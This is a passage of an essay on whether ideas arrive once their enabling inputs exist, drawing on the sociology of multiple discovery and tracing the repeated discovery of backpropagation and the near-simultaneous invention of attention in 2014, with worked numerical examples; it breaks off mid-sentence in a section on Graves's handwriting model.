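# Multiple independent discovery in machine learning as evidence that ideas arrive when inputs allow

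## The claim that ideas arrive when their inputs are available

Multiple independent discovery happens when two or more people find the same thing without learning it from one another. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both worked out calculus in the late seventeenth century, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day. Sociologists call such a discovery a multiple, and a discovery with only one known finder a singleton. Machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs improve from data instead of following hand-written rules, also has multiples. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), the designs that came to dominate the field in the 2010s emerged from several laboratories at nearly the same time,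 after a long dormant period.

Many people take such coincidences as evidence that an idea appears soon after its enabling inputs exist, whoever is working on the problem. Enabling inputs are the things that must be in place before anyone can find an idea or show that it works. In machine learning, they include computing power ("compute"), data, software, earlier ideas and people who care about the problem.

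Part of this claim is close to trivial. Nobody could have flown an airplane before someone built a light and powerful engine, however badly people wanted to fly. The contested part is that ideas arrive soon after their inputs do. Inputs may be necessary for an idea but far from sufficient, and a history of invention can look orderly in hindsight whether or not they are sufficient.

### Ogburn, Thomas and Merton

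The best-known evidence for the argument comes from "Are Inventions Inevitable?", a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas. Using histories of science and technology, they listed about 150 discoveries that more than one person had made independently. The list includes oxygen, the planet Neptune, the telephone and sunspots, which it credits to four astronomers, all in 1611. Ogburn and Thomas left out some doubtful cases, such as the circulation of the blood, where the two candidates had contributed very different amounts, and they admitted that they could not always tell where one contribution ended and another began.

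Ogburn also saw a difficulty that has never been fully resolved. As far as he knew, the wheel had a single origin, even though plenty of societies had rolling logs and domesticated animals. He answered that some further condition must have been missing elsewhere, and that people call such unknown conditions chance. That may well be right. But if a defender of the claim can always explain a late invention by an unlisted input, no late invention can count against it. The claim can be tested only if someone names the inputs before looking at the dates.

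Robert Merton, another American sociologist, took the thesis further in 1961. In a passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* reproduces, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including the apparent singletons. On this view, the singletons, rather than the multiples, need a special explanation. Henry Cavendish's case supports the thesis, because he left many results unpublished at his death and other scientists still made the same discoveries.

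Many singletons can be explained by the fact that once a discovery is widely known, the person who would have made it second reads about it instead. A long list of singletons therefore neither refutes nor supports Merton's thesis. But a thesis that fits both single and multiple discoveries deserves some suspicion.

Merton (1963) was more careful two years later, writing in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that were still poorly identified. Historians know who solved a problem but seldom know how many others tried and failed, so they cannot say how many competent people must work on a problem before someone is likely to solve it within a given time. He warned that if funders cut that number to one or two, "the discovery may become anything but inevitable". This is a large concession, because it makes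 the number of people working on a problem one of the inputs, and nobody knows how many are needed.

Another limitation of the lists, which Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, is that they prove multiples are possible but don't show how common they are. Attempts to measure the rate have produced conflicting results. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, concluded from citation records that breakthroughs usually come in multiples, while *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports far fewer simultaneous discoveries in AI than in physics.

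### Inputs, genius or luck

The claim about inputs has two old alternatives. The genius view is that an idea appears when an unusual person takes up the problem, and might not appear for a long time without that person. The chance view is that many people make many attempts, each with a small probability of success. Inputs set that probability, but luck determines who succeeds and when.

The three views differ on the counterfactual delay, which is how much later an idea would have arrived if its first finder had not found it. On the inputs view the delay would be short, perhaps months or a few years, while on the genius view it would be decades. On the chance view the delay for any single idea could be almost anything, although the average over many ideas might be quite steady.

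Multiples are evidence against the simple genius view, but it is less clear that they favour inputs over luck. If enough people buy lottery tickets, some draws will have two winners, though neither win was inevitable. *Abstracts 1-199*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton's summaries of his own papers, describes a 1979 study that compared genius, zeitgeist and chance as explanations, using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance got the most support, followed by zeitgeist, Simonton's name for the view that the times produce the idea. Simonton later argued in a book that chance is the primary cause and that the other two raise or limit its effect.

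Merton also reconciled genius with multiple discovery. He treated a scientific genius as the equivalent of a considerable number of lesser scientists. Other people would eventually have found everything the genius found, but it would have taken many of them. On this view, a genius supplies a large amount of an ordinary input, concentrated in one person. The delay from losing that person depends on how many others are at work, so the same individual could be nearly irreplaceable in a tiny field and barely missed in a crowded one.

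### Why AI forecasters care

Forecasters who project AI progress from compute, data and research effort need a reason to expect new ideas to keep coming. If ideas follow their inputs, forecasters can reasonably count inputs instead of waiting for a breakthrough nobody can foresee. Some use a production function for ideas, a formula that gives the rate of new ideas from inputs such as researchers, compute and the existing stock of ideas. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply Merton's argument directly to AI. They infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model, existed only from about 2020, and they note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The short gap fits their argument, but it is a single example, and it shows that a large training run followed the hardware,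 not that the ideas in the model did. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they conclude that civilization's course is already more or less fixed. Luke Drago rejects that conclusion in *Technocalvinism* and argues that people can still choose which technologies to advance. A forecaster can agree with Drago and still count inputs, because a forecast needs only a fairly dependable link between inputs and ideas under the choices people are likely to make.

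### What to ask of each case

Claims that two people invented the same thing are easy to overstate. It helps to check whether they had the same idea, whether they worked independently, and how far apart in time they found it.

It is hard to judge whether two people discovered the same thing. Ogburn and Thomas listed the conservation of energy as one discovery made by five people between 1843 and 1847. The historian Thomas Kuhn doubted that it was one discovery. In a passage that Whitty (2014) quotes in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, Kuhn describes a "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the pieces that soon went into the theory. The number of discoverers also depends on how coarsely one describes the idea. Dozens of people invented "a machine that learns from examples", but one exact equation may have a single author. *Re-inventing Willis*, a study of mathematical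 models that people kept reinventing, counts a rediscovery only if the later finder reached the same result in the same way, and nearly everything in its table meets this strict rule. A slightly looser rule is workable for machine learning. Two methods are the same idea if they do essentially the same computation for the same purpose, so that someone who had one would gain little from the other.

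The clearest cases of independent discovery come from people with almost no contact. Takakazu Seki in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland both found the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in formulas for sums of powers. Seki's work was published in 1712 and Bernoulli's in 1713, both after their deaths, and Whitty reports that scholars who looked for a connection between the two judged the discoveries independent. Machine learning has few cases this clear, because its researchers read the same papers, move between the same laboratories and test their programs on the same benchmarks (standard sets of problems for comparing methods). Any of these can be a common cause of separate discoveries, making them less independent than they look.

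Discoveries with a common cause can still count as a multiple, but the common cause changes what the multiple is evidence for. Whitty gives the example of Yitang Zhang and James Maynard, who in 2013 made separate advances on the gaps between prime numbers. Both built on a breakthrough that three other mathematicians had made in 2005, after nearly twenty years of stalemate. The 2013 results suggest that the next step was within reach once the 2005 work existed, but they provide very little evidence about whether the 2005 work was itself bound to come when it did.

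Repeated discoveries also differ in the time between them. In a simultaneous discovery, the finders are close enough in time that the later ones had little chance to hear of the first. In a rediscovery, the later finder doesn't know of an earlier published result. Johannes Kepler classified a family of regular tilings of the plane in 1619, for example, and others did so again in 1887, 1905 and 1907. If the later finder owed nothing to the earlier one, even indirectly, the gap is an upper limit on the counterfactual delay, because the idea would have arrived by the later date even without the first finder.

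A long gap between independent discoveries is therefore evidence both for and against the claim. Gregor Mendel worked out basic rules of heredity in 1865, and three botanists reached them separately in 1900, so no one discoverer was irreplaceable. But the inputs were sufficient for Mendel thirty-five years before anyone else made use of them, and a forecaster who had listed them in 1865 and expected others to make the discovery soon would have been badly wrong. Discoveries made only once have no gap to measure. A forum post, *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, makes the related point that multiples are useful for studying the predictable part of history, while researchers who hope to change its course should study discoveries that nobody else was close to making.

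### Which date counts

An idea can be dated in three ways. The discovery date is when someone first states it in a form that would work. The demonstration date is when someone first shows it working on a problem people care about, and the adoption date is when it becomes standard practice. These dates can fall in the same year or a century apart.

In 1979 the mathematicians Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem that sorts certain groups of permutations (ways of rearranging a set of objects) into types. Most of it was already in a book that Camille Jordan published in 1870. Whitty passes on a suggestion from the mathematician Peter Cameron that the theorem was not much use until a vast classification of finite groups was available, so nobody thought it worth pursuing. On this account, the inputs for discovering the idea were available in 1870, but it was adopted over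 a hundred years later, when the classification made it useful. An argument about whether ideas "arrive when inputs allow" can therefore make no progress until both sides say whether they mean discovery or adoption.

Merton also noticed that a scientist can publish a result that everyone misses until someone rediscovers it and the field takes it up. He thought multiple discoveries were useful because an idea that several people announce has a better chance of being heard.

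### Neural networks in brief

Most of the machine learning cases involve artificial neural networks. The Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) describes these as large collections of nodes, joined by weighted connections, that people train to do a task instead of programming with a fixed set of instructions. Each node does something very simple. It multiplies every number coming in by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

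output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and b is one more adjustable number that shifts the sum. A common choice of f returns zero for any negative sum and leaves positive sums unchanged. Training the network means changing its weights, which store what it has learned.

Designers usually arrange the nodes in layers. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the input layer might hold the brightness of each pixel and the output layer a score for each digit from 0 to 9. The layers between them are called hidden layers, and a "deep" network has many. Some tasks are impossible without hidden layers. One is the rule "one or the other but not both". A network that connects two inputs straight to a single output node of the usual kind can't get all four input combinations right.

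In a feedforward network, numbers pass in one direction from input to output. A recurrent network feeds what it computed at one step back in at the next. This suits sequences such as speech or text. The network takes in one word, updates a set of internal numbers, and combines those numbers with the next word. Unrolled in time, a recurrent network reading a fifty-word sentence looks like a feedforward network fifty layers deep, with the same weights in every layer.

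Training needs a measure of error. A simple one, D, is the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct answers. Gradient descent lowers D in small steps. For each weight, the program works out the derivative ∂D/∂w, which is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes, and then moves the weight the other way:

new w = old w − η × ∂D/∂w

The number η sets the size of the step. If the derivative for some weight is 2 and η is 0.01, the weight goes down by 0.02. The program does this for every weight, checks the error again and repeats, often many thousands of times. Large networks have billions of weights, so it is important to compute all those derivatives efficiently.

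The hardware also matters. Engineers developed graphics processors, or GPUs, to draw images for video games, which means doing the same small calculation for a huge number of pixels at once. Neural networks need much the same thing. Nearly all of their work consists of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, and most of these calculations do not depend on one another, so a GPU can do thousands at once where an ordinary processor does a few. Researchers who switched to GPUs could train bigger networks on more data in the time they had. This let them test, at a useful size, ideas that might have been on paper for years, although the chips contributed no new idea about how a network should learn.

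## Backpropagation, found repeatedly from 1960 to 1986

Gradient descent depends on knowing how the error changes with each weight, and backpropagation is the standard way to calculate this. The program runs the network forwards once, then works backwards from the error at the output, computing the derivative for every weight in one backward pass. Backpropagation became the usual way to train neural networks soon after a 1986 paper made it popular, although neural networks came to dominate machine learning only after 2012.

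Between 1960 and 1986, people studying flight paths, chemical plants, rounding errors, political forecasting and human learning all discovered backpropagation, and most of them had not heard of the others. It may be the most frequently repeated discovery in machine learning. But it fits poorly with the claim that ideas arrive soon after their inputs, because the researchers who most needed the method in the 1960s never found it.

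### The method on a very small network

Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, and leave out the extra number b to keep the arithmetic short. The input x is 4 and the first weight w₁ is 0.275, so the hidden unit receives the sum s = 4 × 0.275 = 1.1. It passes this sum through a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

f(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

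The result, h, is about 0.75. The second weight w₂ is 3, and the output unit passes on what it receives, so the network's answer y is 3 × 0.75 = 2.25. If the correct answer is 1.25, the squared error D is 1.

The backward pass relies on the chain rule from calculus. If D depends on y, and y depends on h, then multiplying the two rates of change gives the rate at which D changes with h. Starting from the output:

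- The error changes with the answer at the rate ∂D/∂y = 2 × (2.25 − 1.25) = 2.
- The second weight multiplies h, so ∂D/∂w₂ = 2 × 0.75 = 1.5.
- The hidden unit affects the answer through w₂, so ∂D/∂h = 2 × 3 = 6.
- The slope of the sigmoid at this point is h × (1 − h) = 0.1875, so ∂D/∂s = 6 × 0.1875 = 1.125.
- The first weight multiplies x, so ∂D/∂w₁ = 1.125 × 4 = 4.5.

Both derivatives are positive, so both weights should go down. With a step size of 0.01, w₁ falls to 0.23 and w₂ to 2.985, and the error drops from 1 to about 0.78.

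The method saves almost no computation with two weights, but in a larger network it saves work by reusing results. If the hidden unit had fifty inputs, the program would get the fifty derivatives by multiplying each input by the same 1.125. If the unit fed several others in the next layer, the program would add up the amounts coming back from each. Without this reuse, it would have to trace every route through the network separately. With ten hidden layers of ten units each, ten billion routes lead from one input to a single output, but they share only 920 connections, and the backward pass visits each connection once.

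The obvious alternative to backpropagation is to nudge one weight slightly, run the network again and see how much the error changes. A network with n weights then needs n + 1 forward passes, one for the starting error and one for each weight. NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and a colleague trained in the mid-1980s to read English text aloud, had 18,629 weights, so nudging would have taken 18,630 forward passes for a single set of derivatives. Griewank (2012) explains in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* that backpropagation computes all the derivatives with a small fixed multiple of the work in the forward pass, however many weights there are. Counting only multiplications, the multiple is about three, so for NETtalk nudging would take roughly 6,000 times as many multiplications as backpropagation. Backpropagation does need more memory, since the program must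 keep the intermediate values from the forward pass until the backward pass needs them.

### Flight paths, chemical plants and rounding errors

The earliest versions of backpropagation come from optimal control, the branch of engineering that works out the best way to steer something. Henry Kelley's 1960 paper, which the Chessprogramming wiki lists as *Gradient Theory of Optimal Flight Paths*, dealt with aircraft and rockets. Suppose an engineer can choose a rocket's thrust at each moment. The rocket's position and speed, together with the chosen thrust, determine its position and speed a moment later. The error is how far the rocket ends up from its target. To improve the choices, the engineer works out how the error depends on the rocket's position and speed just before the end, then a moment earlier, and so on back to the launch. The moments correspond to the layers of a neural network,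 and the thrust settings to its weights.

Arthur Bryson published work on the same approach in 1961, and in 1962 Stuart Dreyfus derived it more simply, using only the chain rule. The neural network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber read the original papers, talked to some of the pioneers, and concluded in *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014) that the 1960s methods were already efficient. They passed derivatives from each layer to the one before it, but did not explicitly address connections that skip layers or the effort that could be saved when most connections are absent. He allows that these refinements may have seemed too obvious to write down.

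*Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* (Dreyfus, 1990) joins all the training examples into one large network and shows that training it is a standard optimal control problem, of the type that Kelley and Bryson's formulas address. Kelley, Bryson and Dreyfus do not count as three independent discoverers, however, because they had worked on the same problems in the same small field, and Dreyfus had been simplifying a method already in print.

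Other fields provide better evidence of independence. A chemical engineer named Ostrovskii found the method in about 1965, by Griewank's dating, and used it on models of chemical processes. Seppo Linnainmaa, a master's student in Helsinki, reached it in 1970 while studying rounding errors. Computers store a limited number of digits, so each operation in a long calculation introduces a tiny error, and Linnainmaa wanted to estimate how much these errors would affect the final result. He needed the derivative of the result with respect to every intermediate number, and the efficient way to compute those derivatives is to start at the end and work backward.

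Linnainmaa's thesis has no neural networks in it. He wrote it in Finnish, published part of it in English only in 1976, and never promoted its method as an efficient way to compute gradients. Few people took notice until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. Yet *Automatic Differentiation* (2015), a survey of computer methods for finding derivatives, describes backpropagation as essentially equivalent to the "reverse mode" that Linnainmaa proposed. Whether this counts as the same discovery depends on how much weight one gives to purpose. Someone who had read the thesis and wanted to train a network would have had very little left to work out, but they would have needed a reason to read a study of rounding errors.

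The barriers between fields lasted a long time. In the summer of 1987, a colleague at Argonne National Laboratory challenged Griewank to name a function whose gradient could not be found with about as much computation as the function itself. While answering, he reinvented backpropagation, a year after *Nature* had published it as a way to train neural networks.

### Werbos at Harvard

Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard in the early 1970s, seems to have been the first to develop backpropagation for neural networks. He says he arrived at it by turning an idea of Sigmund Freud's into mathematics. Freud had suggested that if A causes B, an emotional charge on B flows back to A in proportion to the strength of the link between them. The backward pass works in roughly the same way, with a derivative in place of the charge and a weight in place of the link.

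In Mind Matters News' *Dr. Paul Werbos* (2021), Werbos recalls taking the algorithm to a Harvard professor named Ho in 1970 or 1971 and hearing that it would not work "in a million years". Ho had written a 1969 book with Bryson that Schmidhuber lists among the works containing the control theory version. If the story is accurate, an expert in the underlying mathematics didn't believe the algorithm would train a network. The details need some caution, because Werbos said in a 1993 interview that Ho was on his committee, and in 2021 that he was not.

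Werbos presented a thesis proposal in 1972 that used backpropagation inside a larger theory of intelligence. By his account, the committee told him to take a piece they could understand, and when he presented only the algorithm, they told him it was too simple for a Harvard doctorate. The political scientist Karl Deutsch had a theory of nationalism that several graduate students had failed to fit to real data, and he proposed that success with it should be enough for a degree. Werbos used backpropagation to fit the model and received his doctorate in 1974. He also built the method into a statistics program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), so its first practical use was on economic models.

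Getting other people to notice the work was harder. Werbos presented his thesis, *Beyond Regression*, as a contribution to the behavioral sciences. In 1975 he lent a copy to Laveen Kanal, a specialist in pattern recognition, who let it get buried under other papers and later wondered whether a title mentioning neural networks would have made a difference. A 1978 article advertised a way to get all the derivatives at once, but page limits forced out the appendix that explained how. A paper applying the method to neural networks did not appear until 1982. Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, date the invention to 1971 and say that the work stayed almost unknown.

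Schmidhuber treats the 1981 conference paper, published in 1982, as the first real application of backpropagation to neural networks, and the 1974 thesis as containing only some preliminary discussion of them. The two datings differ by ten years, a large part of the period from 1960 to 1986. The difference depends on whether an unpublished proposal and a short passage in a thesis count as stating the idea in a workable form.

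### Rumelhart, Parker and LeCun

David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, found the method in 1982. He became interested in neural networks at a conference in 1979 and set aside five years to study them. In Brown University Library's *Interview with David E. Rumelhart* (1993), he describes reading *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert about the limits of simple networks, and asking why nobody could train a network with more than one layer. He knew of a rule for training a single layer. He pretended that the units were linear, worked out the derivatives, and then put in sigmoids. He recognized only afterwards that he was doing gradient descent.

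Rumelhart said he had no idea Werbos had worked on the problem. He also mentioned the control theorists, and he believed the Japanese researcher Shun'ichi Amari had found the method in the late 1960s without doing much with it. He regarded these as independent discoveries, "at least three and maybe more". His collaborator Geoffrey Hinton wrote in a 2020 statement, which appears in Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?*, that Rumelhart invented it independently, long after people in other fields. Hinton said their first publications failed to cite earlier inventors because they did not know the history, and that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation himself.

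There is good reason to believe both men. Neither was defending a claim to be first, and Rumelhart's roundabout route doesn't look like that of someone who had seen the answer. Werbos told Mind Matters News that in about 1980 his boss at the US Department of Energy called neural networks the right idea but Werbos the wrong person, and funded Rumelhart's group instead. This complicates the account slightly, but the funding is not evidence that Rumelhart had seen the algorithm.

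Two other people found the method at about the same time. David Parker rediscovered it in 1982, according to Widrow and Lehr, and issued a report on it at MIT in 1985. Yann LeCun, then a student in Paris, published closely related work in 1985. Neural network researchers had missed or ignored the idea for decades, and then three people found it within about three years, probably because more people were looking. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes how researchers in the field lost a scientific controversy in the late 1960s and reopened it in the 1980s. The late discoveries also had a common cause, since the discoverers were all working on a problem that had become famous because earlier researchers failed to solve it.

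Even then the method nearly went unused. When Rumelhart explained it to Hinton in 1982, Hinton told him it would fail because, if all the weights start out equal, every hidden unit gets the same derivative and the units stay identical. Random starting weights easily solve this problem. Hinton also expected the network to get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small step improves but that is worse than the best one. He preferred a rival method, the Boltzmann machine, and worked on it for more than a year before returning to backpropagation. None of his students would program backpropagation, so he programmed it himself over a weekend.

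His first test was to pass eight possible signals through three hidden units and recover them at the output. The hidden units did not show the tidy binary codes he expected, and he was about to dismiss the method when he noticed that the error was zero. In a 1986 *Nature* paper, Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that hidden units could learn useful descriptions of their inputs that no one had programmed. Hinton argues that this result made the method popular. Sejnowski had meanwhile found backpropagation about ten times faster than the Boltzmann machine, and NETtalk was eventually shown on television.

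### The argument over credit

Schmidhuber has argued for years that the wrong people get credit for backpropagation. He credits Linnainmaa with the efficient general method, Kelley and Bryson with its continuous form, and Werbos with its first use in neural networks. In his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, he complains that LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio reviewed the subject in *Nature* and cited their own papers but not the inventors. Synced quotes his general principle that popularizers should get credit for popularizing and inventors for inventing, and that anyone who reinvents something must say so once they find out.

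Hinton concedes most of this in his statement. Schmidhuber is right about priority, and the remaining dispute is about how much credit a clear demonstration deserves. Schmidhuber's list of inventors needs sorting before it can be used to count independent discoveries, because it combines people who trained networks with people who were working on steering rockets or checking arithmetic. Werbos, Rumelhart, Parker and LeCun, and possibly Amari, found the calculation and used it to train networks. Including everyone who found the calculation for any purpose at least doubles the count and moves the first discovery about ten years earlier.

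### Why the researchers of the 1960s missed it

Frank Rosenblatt, at Cornell, invented the perceptron, an early network that learned to classify patterns. Bernard Widrow and his student Ted Hoff, at Stanford, built a similar device called Adaline. Both groups could train one layer of weights and wanted to train more. Rosenblatt usually wired his first layer at random, kept it fixed and trained the second. In a larger machine called Madaline, Widrow trained the first layer and kept the second fixed.

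They came very close. Rosenblatt's 1962 book has a chapter on a "back-propagating error-correction procedure", which used rules of thumb to guess what the hidden units had done wrong and became unstable unless the first layer learned slowly. Widrow had a better method. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Bernard Widrow* (2013), he recalls that he used to find gradients by moving each weight back and forth to see whether performance improved. At his first meeting with Hoff, they came up with a formula that adjusted all the weights of a single unit at once, and Hoff had it running on an analog computer within about half an hour. The formula is gradient descent on the squared error. It does for one layer what the calculation of ∂D/∂w₂ does in the small example above, and they only needed to carry the derivative back one more step to reach backpropagation.

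Widrow's group tried for years, then gave up and moved to antennas, modems and noise filters. In an oral history interview, Widrow said they would have "given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation. According to EncycloReader, he first saw it at a conference in Utah in 1985.

Widrow's own explanation is that his units produced one of two outputs, depending on whether the sum was above or below a threshold. The slope of such a step is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. If zero replaces 0.1875 in the example, ∂D/∂w₁ also becomes zero, so the first weight never moves. Backpropagation could not train networks of step units, so Winter and Widrow were still devising new training rules for them in the late 1980s, in *MADALINE Rule II*.

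The remedy looks easy, which is a problem for this explanation. In 1988 David Andes, at a US Navy weapons center, took one of these later Madaline rules and replaced the step functions with sigmoids. Widrow and his students then realized that the result was mathematically equivalent to backpropagation. Everyone involved knew by then what they were looking for, but Rosenblatt's book already had a section on perceptrons with continuous outputs and a proof about how they learn, so smooth units were available on paper by 1962.

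People probably kept using step functions for two reasons. A step is easier to compute in digital hardware than a smooth curve. Also, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described the nerve cell in 1943 as a device that either fires or doesn't, and most people building artificial neurons copied them. Werbos says he told Minsky in the early 1970s that recordings from real nerves show bursts of varying strength, which would justify a smooth unit. By his account, Minsky replied that everybody knew a neuron was a 1-0 spike generator, and that nobody would believe two non-biologists who said otherwise.

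Distrust of gradient descent is a weaker explanation. Minsky did distrust it. He told Olazaran that backpropagation was "not a good discovery", because it typically took 100,000 repetitions, could not learn anything difficult and was liable to get stuck in local minima. He may have been influenced by his own unpublished learning machine, which Werbos described in 1982 as estimating one derivative at a time by brute force. But Minsky was explaining why he dismissed an idea he remembered Werbos having, not why researchers had failed to think of it. Distrust also cannot account for Widrow, who had built his career on gradient descent.

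Minsky also told Olazaran that in 1970 "the computers were perhaps too slow and expensive to do it". A commenter on the forum post *The perceptron controversy* goes further, arguing that neural networks could not have worked twenty years earlier because the hardware would have cost too much. This is plausible for networks that did something useful, such as NETtalk, which would have been a very demanding project in 1965.

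But slow computers don't explain why nobody found the method or tried it on a toy problem. The standard challenge for networks with hidden layers was exclusive-or ("one or the other but not both"), which a network with two hidden units and nine adjustable numbers can solve. Ten thousand training passes through its four cases take a few million arithmetic operations, which a large computer of the early 1960s could perhaps have done in several minutes. Widrow's group was simulating whole networks, very slowly, on an IBM 1620 soon after 1960, and Linnainmaa's university had the same sort of machine. If anything, scarce computing should have made the method more attractive, because its advantage is that it saves computation. Better hardware did allow earlier demonstrations on networks big enough to impress people.

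The remaining explanation for the delay is luck. Only a few groups were trying to train several layers in the 1960s, and fewer still after the field fell out of favour. If each had a modest chance of finding the answer in a given year, a wait of ten or twenty years would not be very surprising. Merton's warning that nobody knows how many people a problem needs applies here. But luck explains a delay best when the attempts are independent, and these were not, because Rosenblatt and Widrow mostly built on the same model of the neuron and so tended to fail in the same way. A common cause can make separate failures look like stronger evidence of difficulty than they are, just as it can inflate a count of separate discoveries.

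All these recollections date from after backpropagation became famous, and they may make the past seem neater than it was. The all-or-nothing neuron seems to me the best supported explanation, because it follows from the mathematics as well as from memory, but it can't account for so long a delay without the small number of people involved.

A forecaster in 1960 would have had good reason to expect a method for training several layers within a few years. The chain rule was almost three centuries old, control engineers were already applying it in the way the method required, computers could run small networks, and capable people were working on the problem. Werbos took about eleven more years to find the method, and Rumelhart about twenty-two. No single finder was indispensable, since Parker and LeCun would have supplied it by 1985 if neither Werbos nor Rumelhart had. We can now add "willingness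 to use a smooth neuron" to the list of missing inputs, much as Ogburn added an unknown condition for the wheel, but it is hard to imagine anyone listing it in 1960.

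## Attention, found by three groups in 2014

Attention, the operation at the centre of today's large language models, seems to have arrived much more promptly than backpropagation, which took decades to reach the people who most needed it. Three groups published versions of attention between 1 September and 20 October 2014, when neural networks that translate whole sentences were barely a year old. Dzmitry Bahdanau, who devised one version as an intern in Montreal, later called the idea nearly obvious. The three groups were not fully independent, which weakens what looks like machine learning's best example of an idea arriving as soon as its inputs allowed. One group had already read another's paper. Of the remaining two, one included a researcher whose earlier paper on handwriting contained about half the idea, and the other cited that paper.

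### One vector for a whole sentence

The new translation systems had two recurrent networks. The first, an encoder, read an English sentence one word at a time and produced a list of numbers, or vector, that represented the whole sentence. The second, a decoder, wrote the French translation from that vector alone. The vector had the same length, often a thousand numbers or more, whether the sentence had five words or fifty, and translations got worse as sentences got longer.

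Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, give the example of an English sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients to hospital, which ends by mentioning "his status as a health care worker". The ordinary encoder-decoder translated the first half correctly, but the end of its French sentence was about "his state of health".

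Attention keeps a separate vector for every source word. Before writing each French word, the decoder gives every source position a score for how relevant it is at that moment. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

weightⱼ = exp(scoreⱼ) / (exp(score₁) + exp(score₂) + …)

The decoder then takes the average of the source vectors, using these weights, and works from the result.

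Suppose the words of a three-word sentence get the scores 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three words have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the weighted average is (0.76, 0.33), which is mostly the first word's vector with some of the other two mixed in. For the next French word, the decoder computes new scores and gets a different mixture.

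Softmax lets the system learn by gradient descent because small changes in the scores change the weights. If the first score rises from 2 to 2.1, the first weight rises from 0.67 to 0.69, and backpropagation can measure the effect on the error. If the system simply took the word with the highest score, the first word would still win after the same rise, so the derivative would be zero and gradient descent couldn't learn from it. Widrow met this obstacle with his all-or-nothing units in the 1960s. The scores come from a small network trained with the rest of the system, so nobody has to label which English word goes with which French one. Given "European Economic Area", the trained system matched "zone" to "Area" and then worked backwards through the other two words.

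Bahdanau and his colleagues trained systems with and without attention for about 110 hours each on the same type of graphics card. They measured the results in BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. The system without attention scored 17.8 and the one with it scored 26.8, despite completing fewer than half as many training updates, so extra hardware can't explain the gain. With 252 hours of training, the attention system reached 28.5. Moses, an established system that did not rely on neural networks, scored 33.3, but the attention system was slightly ahead on sentences without unfamiliar words, at 36.2 to 35.6.

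### Three papers in seven weeks

On 20 October 2014, seven weeks after the Montreal paper, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) at Google DeepMind described the same operation in *Neural Turing Machines*, but for a different purpose. They wanted a neural network that could use a separate memory, as a computer program does, and learn simple procedures such as copying and sorting from examples. A computer reads one memory address at a time, another hard choice that gradient descent can't learn from, so they made reading "blurry". The network produces a vector called a key and compares it with every row of the memory. It multiplies each similarity by an adjustable strength, applies softmax to get weights, and returns the weighted average of the rows.

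The strength controls how sharply the network focuses. Doubling the scores in the example above to 4, 2 and 0 would change the weights to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Unlike the translation system, the Neural Turing Machine could also write to its memory and shift its focus by a set number of rows. But for reading, the two designs differ only in how they compute the scores. Someone who had one would have gained little from the other, so they count as the same idea under the rule adopted earlier.

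The third paper is a weaker case. *Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2014), posted on 15 October, describes a system built at Facebook to answer questions about a stored set of facts. Told that Joe picked up the milk, went to the office and left the milk there, it should be able to answer where the milk is. The system scored every stored sentence against the question, took the best match, and used the question and that match together to look for a second sentence. Because it selected individual sentences instead of taking a soft average over all of them, it needed training data in which someone had marked the sentences that supported each answer. The soft average let the other two systems learn where to look without such labels.

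The work on memory networks was not clearly independent either. The first version of the paper cites the Montreal work and describes it as a variant of memory networks for translation. Weston's group may well have had its main idea before reading about translation, but the paper can't establish that. In the final version, Weston and colleagues point out that they submitted their work just before the Neural Turing Machine paper appeared. A blog post, *Memory Networks Weston et al. 2015* (2016), describes how close those two papers were and raises the possibility that this was "an idea whose time has come". Perhaps that was true of trainable memory. Soft attention reached memory networks in March 2015, when Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, replaced the hard choice with a weighted average. They openly built on earlier work and did not present soft attention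 as a separate discovery, describing their model as, among other things, a version of the Montreal system with several rounds of reading.

### A common source in handwriting

Alex Graves, the first author of the Neural Turing Machine paper, had published something very similar a year earlier. In *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013), he trained a network to turn typed text into realistic pen strokes. The record of a pen's movement is about twenty-five times as long as the text, and the network has to know at each moment which letter it is writing. Graves gave it a soft window that slides along the text. In the simplest case, the weight on the letter at position u is

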